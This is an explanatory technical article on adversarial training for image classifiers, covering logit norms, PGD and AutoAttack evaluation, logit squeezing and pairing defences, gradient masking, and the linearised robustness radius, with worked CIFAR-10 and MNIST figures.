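# Adversarial training, logit norms and robust accuracy in image classifiers

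## Logits, their norm and robust accuracy

A neural network can misclassify an image when someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images that an attack has already altered. This produces smaller logits (the raw scores from which a classifier picks its answer) than training on unaltered images does. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) found in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that stronger attacks in training shrink the logits further. These results don't show whether small logits make the network less sensitive to changes in its input or are only a side effect of whatever does. Small logits may also only make some attacks fail, so that the network looks more robust than it is.

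### Logits, softmax and loss

The usual test bed for this research is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes an image and returns ten real numbers, called logits, one for each class. Logits can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

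Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a cat and returns 4 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for frog, 0 for bird, deer and horse, −1 for airplane and ship, −2 for truck and −3 for automobile. There are several ways to measure how large these logits are, and they give different values. The maximum logit is 4. The logit gap, meaning the logit of the true class minus that of its strongest competitor, is 4 − 2 = 2. The logit norm is the length of the whole list treated as a vector. The squares of the ten logits add up to 36, so the norm is √36 = 6. The logit norm for a whole dataset is the average of the norms over its images.

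To turn logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here the ten exponentials sum to about 68.6, of which the cat accounts for 54.6, so the network assigns 79.6% to cat, 10.8% to dog and 4.0% to frog. The probability of the predicted class is the network's confidence. Training then needs a number that measures how wrong the output is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class y:

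loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the cat this comes to 0.229. A loss of exactly zero would require a probability of exactly one, which no finite logits can produce. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows that the loss in adversarial training likewise approaches its minimum only as the gaps in favour of the correct class grow without limit.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

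An attacker who could change an image without limit could defeat any classifier by replacing the cat with a dog, so research on adversarial attacks limits the change. The most common limit is on the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. On CIFAR-10, where colour values run from 0 to 255, the limit is usually 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image as a valid image within the limit that the classifier assigns to a different class. In the cat example, the attacker needs a permitted change that closes the gap of 2 between the cat and dog logits, such as one that lowers the cat logit by 1.1 and raises the dog logit by 1.1.

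Finding the worst permitted perturbation exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, point out), so attacks search for a good approximation. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss. It moves every value by a fixed step in that direction, clips any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the clipping:

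x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) ]

This update uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size has no effect unless it is zero. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step as large as the budget allows.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ and the perturbation δ:

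min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ within the budget of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which runs PGD on each batch of images. The outer minimisation then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch, as in ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within the budget of 8. They justified the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not quite hold in practice, because the outputs of real networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in their runs.

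### Robust accuracy and how to measure it

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, so papers report the share of images on which a particular attack failed. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

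The tightness of the bound depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, but scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Gowal and colleagues warn that robust accuracies from different evaluations are hard to compare. In their example, a large network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. That ten-point difference is larger than many of the improvements reported for defences.

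Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that whoever tests a defence no longer makes such choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting with large steps, halving them when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far. One of these maximises the cross-entropy and the other a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, using only the scores that the network returns and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

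Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of the model of Mądry and colleagues fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack is now the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. As of spring 2026, the top network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images. A standardly trained network, listed for comparison, reaches 94.78% on unperturbed images and 0.0% under attack. The robust network is thus 1.1 points less accurate on unperturbed images, but *VanillaBench*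 (2026) reports gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points between robust CIFAR-10 models and standardly trained networks of the same architecture.

Some reported figures are higher than 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowers this to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest figure that any evaluation has established. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.63% for a classifier whose output is partly random, under a version of AutoAttack meant for such models. RobustBench does not admit randomised defences. Its rules, set out by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *RobustBench*, require a deterministic network with generally non-zero gradients and no optimisation loop inside it, because defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without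 adding much robustness.

### Rescaling and shifting the logits

We can multiply all ten logits of the cat photograph by the same positive number, or add the same number to each.

| Logits | Norm | Maximum logit | Logit gap | Confidence | Loss | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 2 | 79.6% | 0.229 | cat |
| Multiplied by ½ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 44.6% | 0.807 | cat |
| Multiplied by 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 99.7% | 0.003 | cat |
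| Multiplied by 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 | over 99.99% | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | cat |
| 10 added to each | 32.2 | 14 | 2 | 79.6% | 0.229 | cat |

Multiplying all ten logits by the same positive constant changes their norm, the confidence and the loss, but not the prediction, because the largest logit stays the largest. This holds for every perturbed version of the photograph as well as for the original, so the same permitted perturbations fool the network before and after, and its true robust accuracy is unchanged. A trained network's logits can be rescaled by multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by the constant. For example, a network with an average logit norm of 6 can be turned into one with a norm of 0.006 or 6,000 that classifies every image the same way.

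A raw norm therefore cannot by itself determine how robust a network is, and neither can the logit gap. Halving the logits halves the gap, but it also halves the effect of every perturbation on the gap. If a perturbation reduces a gap of 2 by 2.2, then after halving it reduces a gap of 1 by 1.1, and the prediction changes from cat to dog in both cases.

Adding a constant c to every logit has even less effect. It multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities, loss and gap don't change. Only the norm and the maximum logit do. For K classes, the new squared norm is the old one plus 2c times the sum of the logits plus Kc². The logits for the cat sum to zero, so their new squared norm is 36 + 10c², or 1,036 for c = 10. Two networks with identical probabilities for every image can therefore have very different logit norms. Subtracting the mean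 from each list of logits removes this ambiguity and gives the smallest norm that any shift can produce, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of scale.

The logit norm of a trained network may still carry information, because training minimises the loss, and the loss depends on the scale of the logits even though the predictions do not. If the photograph shows a cat, as the network predicts, tripling the logits cuts the loss from 0.229 to 0.003. If it shows a dog, tripling them raises the loss from 2.229 to 6.003, while halving them lowers it to 1.807. Over a whole training set, the best scale depends on how often the network errs and by how much. Logit size may therefore reflect how hard the training task was, even though it has no fixed arithmetical connection with robustness.

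Scale can also distort the measurement. Croce and Hein write out the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image, which is the quantity that PGD follows:

∇ₓ loss = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ z_i

When the cat's logits are multiplied by 10, p_y is about two billionths below 1, and every coefficient in the formula is that small or smaller. At still larger scales, the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Small logits have a milder effect, which is to change the direction of the gradient. Of the weight that the formula spreads over the nine wrong classes, the dog, the nearest rival, receives 53% in the original example, 95% when the logits are tripled and 30% when they are halved. An attack on a network with small logits therefore gives more weight to classes that are far from winning.

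Gradient masking is any case in which a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. The measured robust accuracy is then higher than the true robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein tested how logit scale affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time on 1,000 test images, with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Without rescaling, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits, which doesn't change the model's decisions, gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. In the full evaluation, the model's accuracy was 81.30% on unperturbed images, 79.67% under the self-adjusting PGD on the cross-entropy, and 40.22% under AutoAttack as a whole. The result shows that a change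 of scale alone can greatly change a reported robust accuracy. It doesn't show that small logits make attacks overestimate robustness, because the logits in this case were too large for the attack.

For this reason, the second version of PGD in AutoAttack uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are scaled or shifted. The basic form of this loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the logit gap by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat, this ratio is 2/3 in every row of the table. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested, the attack with a targeted version of this loss was at most 12 points worse than the best single attack, while the attack with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse. Robust accuracy measured only with cross-entropy PGD is therefore weak evidence for any defence that works by changing the size of the logits.

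## Penalties on logit size and the attacks that defeated them, 2016 to 2018

Before anyone reported that adversarial training shrinks logits, several groups tried to make networks robust by directly controlling the logits or the softmax confidence computed from them. This approach was attractive because an extra loss term adds almost no computation, whereas adversarial training runs an attack at every training step. The early proposals differed on whether to lower or raise confidence.

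### Lower confidence or higher confidence

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow proposed label smoothing as a defence in 2016, in a chapter of *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*, edited by Hazan, Papandreou and Tarlow. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) defines label smoothing as lowering the true class's target to 1 − s and giving each of the N − 1 wrong classes s/(N − 1), where s is a small constant. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 0.9 and about 0.011. The cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match these targets, which requires the true class's logit to exceed each of the others by log 81, or about 4.4. With ordinary targets, a larger gap always lowers the cross-entropy.

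According to Song and colleagues, label smoothing was meant to achieve the effect of defensive distillation with less computation. Defensive distillation is an earlier defence that trains a student network on a teacher's softened probabilities. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that label smoothing helped against the one-step attack FGSM, but not against a slower, more precise iterative attack based on the derivatives of the network's outputs.

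Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, pushed confidence the other way. They added a penalty on the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

The entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. For the cat photograph it is 0.81, and tripling all ten logits cuts it to about 0.02.

They reasoned that logits change almost linearly under very small perturbations, so the smallest perturbation that changes the class is roughly the logit gap divided by the rate at which the attack closes it. They replaced this rate with its average over the dataset, so only the gap differed between images. In every network they examined, many images had gaps close to zero, and the second-ranked class overtook the first in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50/255. Widening the gaps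 should therefore leave fewer images vulnerable to attack.

The entropy penalty widened the gaps, and robust accuracy rose on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network kept its 94% accuracy on unperturbed images, while one MNIST network lost 0.8 points. The main test was a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Cubuk and colleagues also used PGD in one MNIST comparison.

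The least-likely-class attack is a mild test of this idea because it targets the lowest-scoring class rather than the runner-up, which their own analysis identified as the danger. The wider gaps between logits are also weak evidence for the explanation, because multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 would widen the gaps too, without removing any adversarial examples.

The entropy penalty also brought no significant improvement against black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the network and typically builds adversarial images on a different one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) had already reported a similar pattern in defensive distillation. FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients, but it succeeded at every distillation temperature tested when it used the gradients of a substitute network trained to imitate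 the distilled one. The paper's explanation was that distillation flattens the gradients around the training images, while the undistilled substitute still has usable ones. A defence that helps only when the attacker uses the defended network's gradients may therefore hide adversarial examples rather than remove them. The entropy penalty may do the same, but its lack of improvement against black-box attacks doesn't prove it.

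### Pairing and squeezing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) penalized the logits rather than the probabilities in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They pointed out that label smoothing does not limit the size of the logits, which can be very large as long as the probabilities are smooth.

They tested three penalties. Write z(x) for the logits of a training image x, x̃ for an adversarially perturbed version of x, and x′ for another unperturbed image chosen at random, usually of a different class:

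- Adversarial logit pairing: training loss + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖²
- Clean logit pairing: loss on unperturbed images + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²
- Logit squeezing: loss on unperturbed images + λ · average of ‖z(x)‖

The main version of adversarial logit pairing trains with a cross-entropy loss on a mixture of unperturbed and perturbed images. The other two penalties need no adversarial images, but they worked best with Gaussian noise added to the training images.

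Adversarial pairing penalizes changes in the logits when an attacker alters the image, while squeezing penalizes the size of the logits. If a network's logits have a norm of 60 on both versions of the cat photograph and the two lists of logits are identical, the pairing penalty is zero and the squeezing penalty is 60. If the logits are tiny, the squeezing penalty is close to zero even when a permitted perturbation reverses their order.

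Clean logit pairing looks odd, since it pulls the logits of a cat towards those of a truck. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control, to separate the effect of the pairing term from that of the adversarial images, and were surprised when it gave high robust accuracy. They guessed that the network was learning to produce smaller logits, and tried squeezing to test the guess. The arithmetic supports them. For two images drawn independently, the average squared distance between their logits is

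average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² = 2 · (average of ‖z(x)‖² − ‖average of z(x)‖²)

which is twice the variance of the logits over the dataset. If the average logits are zero, clean pairing is simply a penalty on the squared norm.

Even the adversarial pairing penalty depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose an attack changes the prediction from cat to dog by lowering the cat logit by 1.1 and raising the dog logit by 1.1. The pairing penalty is 1.1² + 1.1² = 2.42. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the penalty to 0.0242, but the attack still succeeds. Only the cross-entropy term discourages shrinking the logits this way, because it rises as correct predictions lose confidence.

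On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, against 93.2% for adversarial training and 96.4% for adversarial pairing. Noise alone accounted for about 25%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean pairing reached 39.1%, against 44.4% for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues later used squeezing with noise to imitate adversarial training.

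The claim that drew most attention was about ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes on which no defence had withstood strong attacks. Adversarial pairing raised the reported robust accuracy there from 1.5%, the score of an earlier defence by Kurakin and colleagues, to 27.9% at a budget of 16/255. Kannan and colleagues also ran adversarial training without pairing, on 53 machines, and it scored 3.9%, so they attributed a gain of 24 points to pairing. The attacks were targeted, meaning they had to make the classifier assign each image to a chosen wrong class, and none took more than ten steps. In a comparison on a different architecture, label smoothing scored 1.6% and adversarial pairing scored 30.2%.

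### The attack on the ImageNet model

Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6%. When the attack counted any wrong class as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

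Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but it does not strictly refute the 27.9% measured on a different network. The released network was also trained on the loss on unperturbed images plus the pairing term, without the mixture of perturbed images that the paper mainly recommended.

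Engstrom and colleagues criticised the logit pairing objective for departing from adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst perturbation the attack can find. Logit pairing combined with the loss on unperturbed images instead trains the model to classify the original image correctly and produce similar logits for the perturbed one. The perturbed images also came from targeted attacks, so training looked for changes that led to one particular wrong class and could miss changes that led more easily to another.

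Their plots of the loss around individual test images showed a bumpier surface than a standardly trained network's, sometimes with a depression around the original image. PGD needed more steps on this surface but still found adversarial examples. Accuracy under a ten-step attack had therefore depended, at least in part, on how many steps PGD needed to find them.

### A search over step sizes and restarts

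Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, the penalties that take little computation. Kannan and colleagues had released no models trained with either penalty, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, with Gaussian noise as the original paper prescribed. They attacked each network with PGD on 1,000 test images, searching over the step size and number of steps and restarting from many random points. They counted an image as robust only if every restart failed.

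The default attack on MNIST took 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point. The strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starting points. The attacks on CIFAR-10 had a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. The default took ten steps of 2/255, and the strongest took 400 steps of 4/255 from 100 starting points.

| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
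|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial pairing, cross-entropy on unperturbed images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

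Under the default attack on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked 11 points more robust than adversarial training, but under the strongest attack it was 5 points less robust. Both networks lost accuracy as the attack improved, as any network may when a stronger attack tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, but the squeezed network lost nearly all of its accuracy. The contrast was larger on MNIST, where squeezing lost 65.6 points and adversarial training lost 7.2.

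Mosbach and colleagues did not exactly replicate the original squeezed MNIST network. Theirs scored 70.6% under the same default attack on which the original had scored 86.4%, so a better-tuned network might retain somewhat more than 5.0%. But accuracy also collapsed on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where squeezing fell from 12.8% to 0.8% and clean pairing from 12.2% to 0.7%. It is hard to attribute the failure on all three datasets to poor tuning.

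### How a distorted loss surface stalls PGD

PGD follows the gradient of the loss to search for a permitted perturbation that increases it, and any such perturbation with a high enough loss produces an adversarial example. On a ten-class dataset, a loss of at least −log 0.1, about 2.3, is sufficient, because the true class then has a probability of at most 10% and some wrong class must have at least as high a probability.

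PGD can start almost anywhere if the loss rises steadily towards the edge of the perturbation budget. But the loss surfaces that Mosbach and colleagues plotted for logit squeezing and clean logit pairing had many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss. If PGD reaches one where the loss is too low to cause a misclassification, the gradient keeps leading it back there, and more steps of the same size don't help. The attack then fails, and the evaluation counts the image as robust.

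Larger steps can carry the attack over a small peak. On MNIST, a step of 0.2 covers two thirds of the budget, and a single run with steps this large, and more of them, lowered the squeezed network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%. Adding restarts lowered it further, to 5.0%. If only one starting point in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding one, 100 runs have about a 10% chance, and 10,000 runs will almost certainly find one. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images on the clean-pairing network, and for some images the attack succeeded only from a good starting point.

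This is gradient masking, though not the kind that very large logits cause by making the gradient vanish. The gradients PGD followed were non-zero but pointed in the wrong directions. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed points, had the same difficulty. With one restart, it reduced the squeezed MNIST network's accuracy only to 54.1%.

Small logits alone cannot produce such a surface. With two classes, the cross-entropy rises exactly when the logit gap falls, at any scale, so dividing a finished network's logits by ten leaves every local maximum where it was. With more classes, rescaling changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class and can move its maxima, but it doesn't move the maxima and minima of the logit gaps themselves. The distortion must come mainly from the function the network learns under the penalty. Mosbach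 and colleagues show that this happens but do not derive it from the penalty. One plausible reason is that squeezing limits the logits only at the noisy training images, and training does not search the rest of the permitted region for a perturbation that changes the class.

Label smoothing has a similar problem. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it defeats most gradient-based attacks and gives higher measured robust accuracy than most accepted defences, but does not provide stable robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined heavy smoothing with training on a one-step attack and showed that smoothing can mask gradients even during adversarial training.

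### Pairing on perturbed images

Adversarial pairing remained robust on MNIST. A network trained with the cross-entropy on unperturbed images and the pairing term, but no separate loss on perturbed images, had 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 88.0% for adversarial training. The difference is nine of the 1,000 test images, too small to rank the methods, but it means that the pairing term could replace the adversarial loss. Training still needed an attack to produce the perturbed image in each pair, so this result does not support the penalties that need no attack during training.

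The loss surface of this network was also distorted, with a local maximum at the original image, yet 10,000 restarts lowered its accuracy by only about five points. A distorted surface is therefore a reason to try a stronger attack, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks robustness. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether pairing's advantage over adversarial training was real or a remaining effect of the distortion. The evidence for real robustness is somewhat stronger on CIFAR-10, where pairing without a separate adversarial loss kept 10.7% accuracy, 4 points more than adversarial training, and 100 restarts had lowered its accuracy by only one point.

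The advantage did not carry over to Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy under attack there fell from 17.2% to 0.8% for pairing without a separate adversarial loss, and from 31.8% to 3.6% for a released model that Kannan and colleagues had first trained on the full ImageNet. With adversarial training on targeted attacks, it was still 16.3%. Adding the pairing term raised this to 16.5% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 41.2% to 37.0%.

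## Adversarial training found to shrink logits, 2019

The logit penalties of 2018 were based on a guess that small logits make a network robust. Shafahi and colleagues instead measured what adversarial training does to logits. Their adversarially trained networks had smaller logits, and smaller logit gaps, than standardly trained ones. One might expect wider gaps, since the attack lowers the true class's logit on every training image and the network must learn to keep that logit highest. To explain how a network with smaller gaps can be harder to fool, they compared the gap with the rate at which an attacker can close it.

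### The linearised radius

Take an image of class y and some wrong class j. A small perturbation δ changes each logit by roughly δ · ∇z, the sum over all colour values of the change in that value times the logit's gradient there. The network therefore switches from y to j when

z_y + δ · ∇z_y < z_j + δ · ∇z_j

Moving the logits to one side and the gradients to the other, and writing g for the difference ∇z_y − ∇z_j, gives

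z_y − z_j < −δ · g

The left side is the logit gap between the two classes, which the attacker cannot choose. The attacker can choose δ, as long as no colour value moves by more than ε, and wants the right side to be as large as possible. Each colour value contributes −δ_i g_i, which is largest when δ_i has the full size ε and the opposite sign to g_i. The best perturbation is therefore δ = −ε · sign(g), and it makes the right side equal to ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. That sum is the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁, or gradient gap. The class changes once

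ε > (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The fraction on the right is the linearised radius, the size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that should change the prediction from y to j if the gradients stay constant. With ten classes there are nine such fractions, and the smallest estimates how large a perturbation must be to cause a misclassification.

Suppose an image has only three colour values, a logit gap of 2 and a gradient difference of (3, −1, 0.5). The gradient gap is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the radius is 2/4.5, or about 0.44. Moving the three values by −0.44, +0.44 and −0.44 lowers the logit gap by about 1.33 + 0.44 + 0.22 = 2, which closes it.

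Cubuk and colleagues had averaged the denominator of nearly the same fraction over the dataset. Shafahi and colleagues computed it for each image, and it changes the picture. Consider two invented networks and one image, with colour values from 0 to 1, so that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.031:

| Network | Logit gap | Gradient gap | Linearised radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
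| B | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| A with its logits divided by five | 2 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

Network B's logit gap is a fifth of A's, but its gradient gap is 250 times smaller, so its radius is 50 times larger and exceeds the budget. Dividing A's logits by five gives A the same logit gap as B but doesn't change its radius, because the gradients shrink by the same factor. B is robust because its gradient gap is low relative to its logit gap, and a small logit gap can occur with or without that low ratio.

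According to the formula, training can make a network more robust in three ways. It can enlarge the logit gap, shrink the gradients of the individual logits, or align those gradients so that any perturbation that lowers the true class's logit also lowers those of competing classes, and the gap barely changes.

### How well the formula predicts accuracy

Shafahi and colleagues checked the formula by counting the test images whose radius exceeded the budget and comparing that share with measured accuracy under one-step attacks. They ran these attacks on both the cross-entropy and the logit gap.

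| Network | Predicted | Measured, attack on cross-entropy | Measured, attack on logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

The close agreement for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is a limited test of the formula, because the formula and the one-step attack both use only the gradient at the original image. Both miss any changes in the gradient farther from that image. Under 20 steps of PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, the same network's accuracy was 45.84%, so the formula overestimates its robustness by at least nine percentage points.

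On MNIST the error is in the opposite direction and much larger. The attack budget is 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white, and the logits do not change linearly over that distance. The formula predicts that 43% of the images would fall to an attack, but about 5% did, and even 40 steps of PGD left the network at 93.20% accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues call the approximation a good ballpark figure on MNIST, which overstates its accuracy. It does rank the networks correctly on both datasets, predicting that almost no images withstand attack after standard training and that more than half do after adversarial training. This makes it good enough for studying which part of the fraction adversarial training changes, but not for predicting how robust a particular network is.

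### Smaller gaps and much smaller gradients

Histograms over the test images showed that adversarial training reduced both the logit gap and the gradient gap. The gradient gap shrank far more, so the radius, which is the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap, grew. The gradients of the different classes also became slightly better aligned. The pattern was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The smaller gap came partly from smaller logits. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the logits of networks trained with no attack, a weak attack and a strong one. On MNIST, the weak attack took two PGD steps of 0.2 and the strong one took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the weak attack took two steps of 5/255 and the strong one took seven steps of 2/255. Both attacks had the same budget on each dataset. Logits were largest without an attack, smaller with the weak attack and smallest with the strong one, but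 the gap shrank by more than the logits did.

Later work builds on this observation, but it is only an ordering of three training conditions. Shafahi and colleagues did not compute a correlation between logit norm and robust accuracy, and three conditions would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The conditions also differ in everything else that adversarial training changes. The gradients shrank together with the logits, and the histograms don't show whether one caused the other.

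Shafahi and colleagues attributed the smaller logit gaps to the difficulty of the training task, since a network under attack makes more errors and cross-entropy penalizes confident errors. But they also suspected that the logit gap and the gradient gap were "inherently linked", because adversarial training never reduced the gradients without also reducing the logit gap. If so, shrinking the logits directly might also shrink the gradients, which they then tested.

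### Squeezing with and without noise

The interventions were the logit squeezing of Kannan and colleagues and label smoothing. Each ran with and without Gaussian noise on the training images, and no network trained on adversarial examples. The MNIST results form a simple grid of accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack:

| Training on MNIST | No noise | Noise with standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
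| No penalty | about 0% | 11.24% |
| Logit squeezing, coefficient 2 | 0.00% | 79.13% |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.2 | 0.00% | 76.81% |

Shafahi and colleagues don't report a 40-step result for the top-left cell, but Mosbach and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy for an MNIST network with standard training under a similar attack. A second network, trained with noise alone, scored 11.75%.

Squeezing alone gave no accuracy under attack and noise alone gave little, but the two together reached 79%. If their effects simply added up, the combination would have scored about 11%. The squeezing-only network is a weak control because it had learned the task poorly, classifying only 64.14% of unperturbed test images correctly, against 99.21% for the one with noise. A weaker penalty without noise would have been a fairer control, but the tables don't include one. Label smoothing provides a fairer comparison,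 because its network without noise classified 99.36% of unperturbed images correctly and still scored zero under attack, as did networks with smoothing strengths of 0.75 and 0.95.

These zeros are strong evidence against the idea that small logits are enough. Label smoothing limits the logit gap, and the histograms show that the gap collapsed. The gradient gap also fell, as Shafahi and colleagues had hoped, but the smaller logit gap completely cancelled the benefit, and robustness dropped slightly. Much the same happened to network A when we divided its logits by five.

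With added noise, the gradient gap no longer fell in proportion to the logit gap, but much faster. According to Shafahi and colleagues, a penalty computed on unperturbed photographs constrains the network only at images that look like photographs, while an attack moves the image slightly away from them. Noise moves the training images away too, so the network learns to keep its logits small in the surrounding region.

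A short calculation makes this more precise. If n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the logits change linearly over the distance it covers, then

average of ‖z(x + n)‖² ≈ ‖z(x)‖² + σ² · (sum of the squared gradients of all the logits)

The first term is ordinary squeezing. The second is a penalty on sensitivity, and it appears only when noise and squeezing are combined. Because the cross-entropy still falls as the logit gap grows, the total loss is lowest when the network keeps some gap and reduces its gradients, which a larger radius requires. The calculation uses the squared norm, whereas the actual penalty used the norm itself, and noise of 0.5 on MNIST is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate. The calculation still suggests that noise makes a penalty on logit size also penalize sensitivity.

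With label smoothing of 0.2, accuracy under attack rose from 15.59% at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 to 70.97% at 0.3 and 76.86% at 0.4, then fell to 66.34% at 0.7. Accuracy varied less across moderate squeezing coefficients, with 72.44% at 0.5, 79.13% at 2 and 78.21% at 5. At a coefficient of 10, training collapsed and the network did little better than guessing, even on unperturbed digits.

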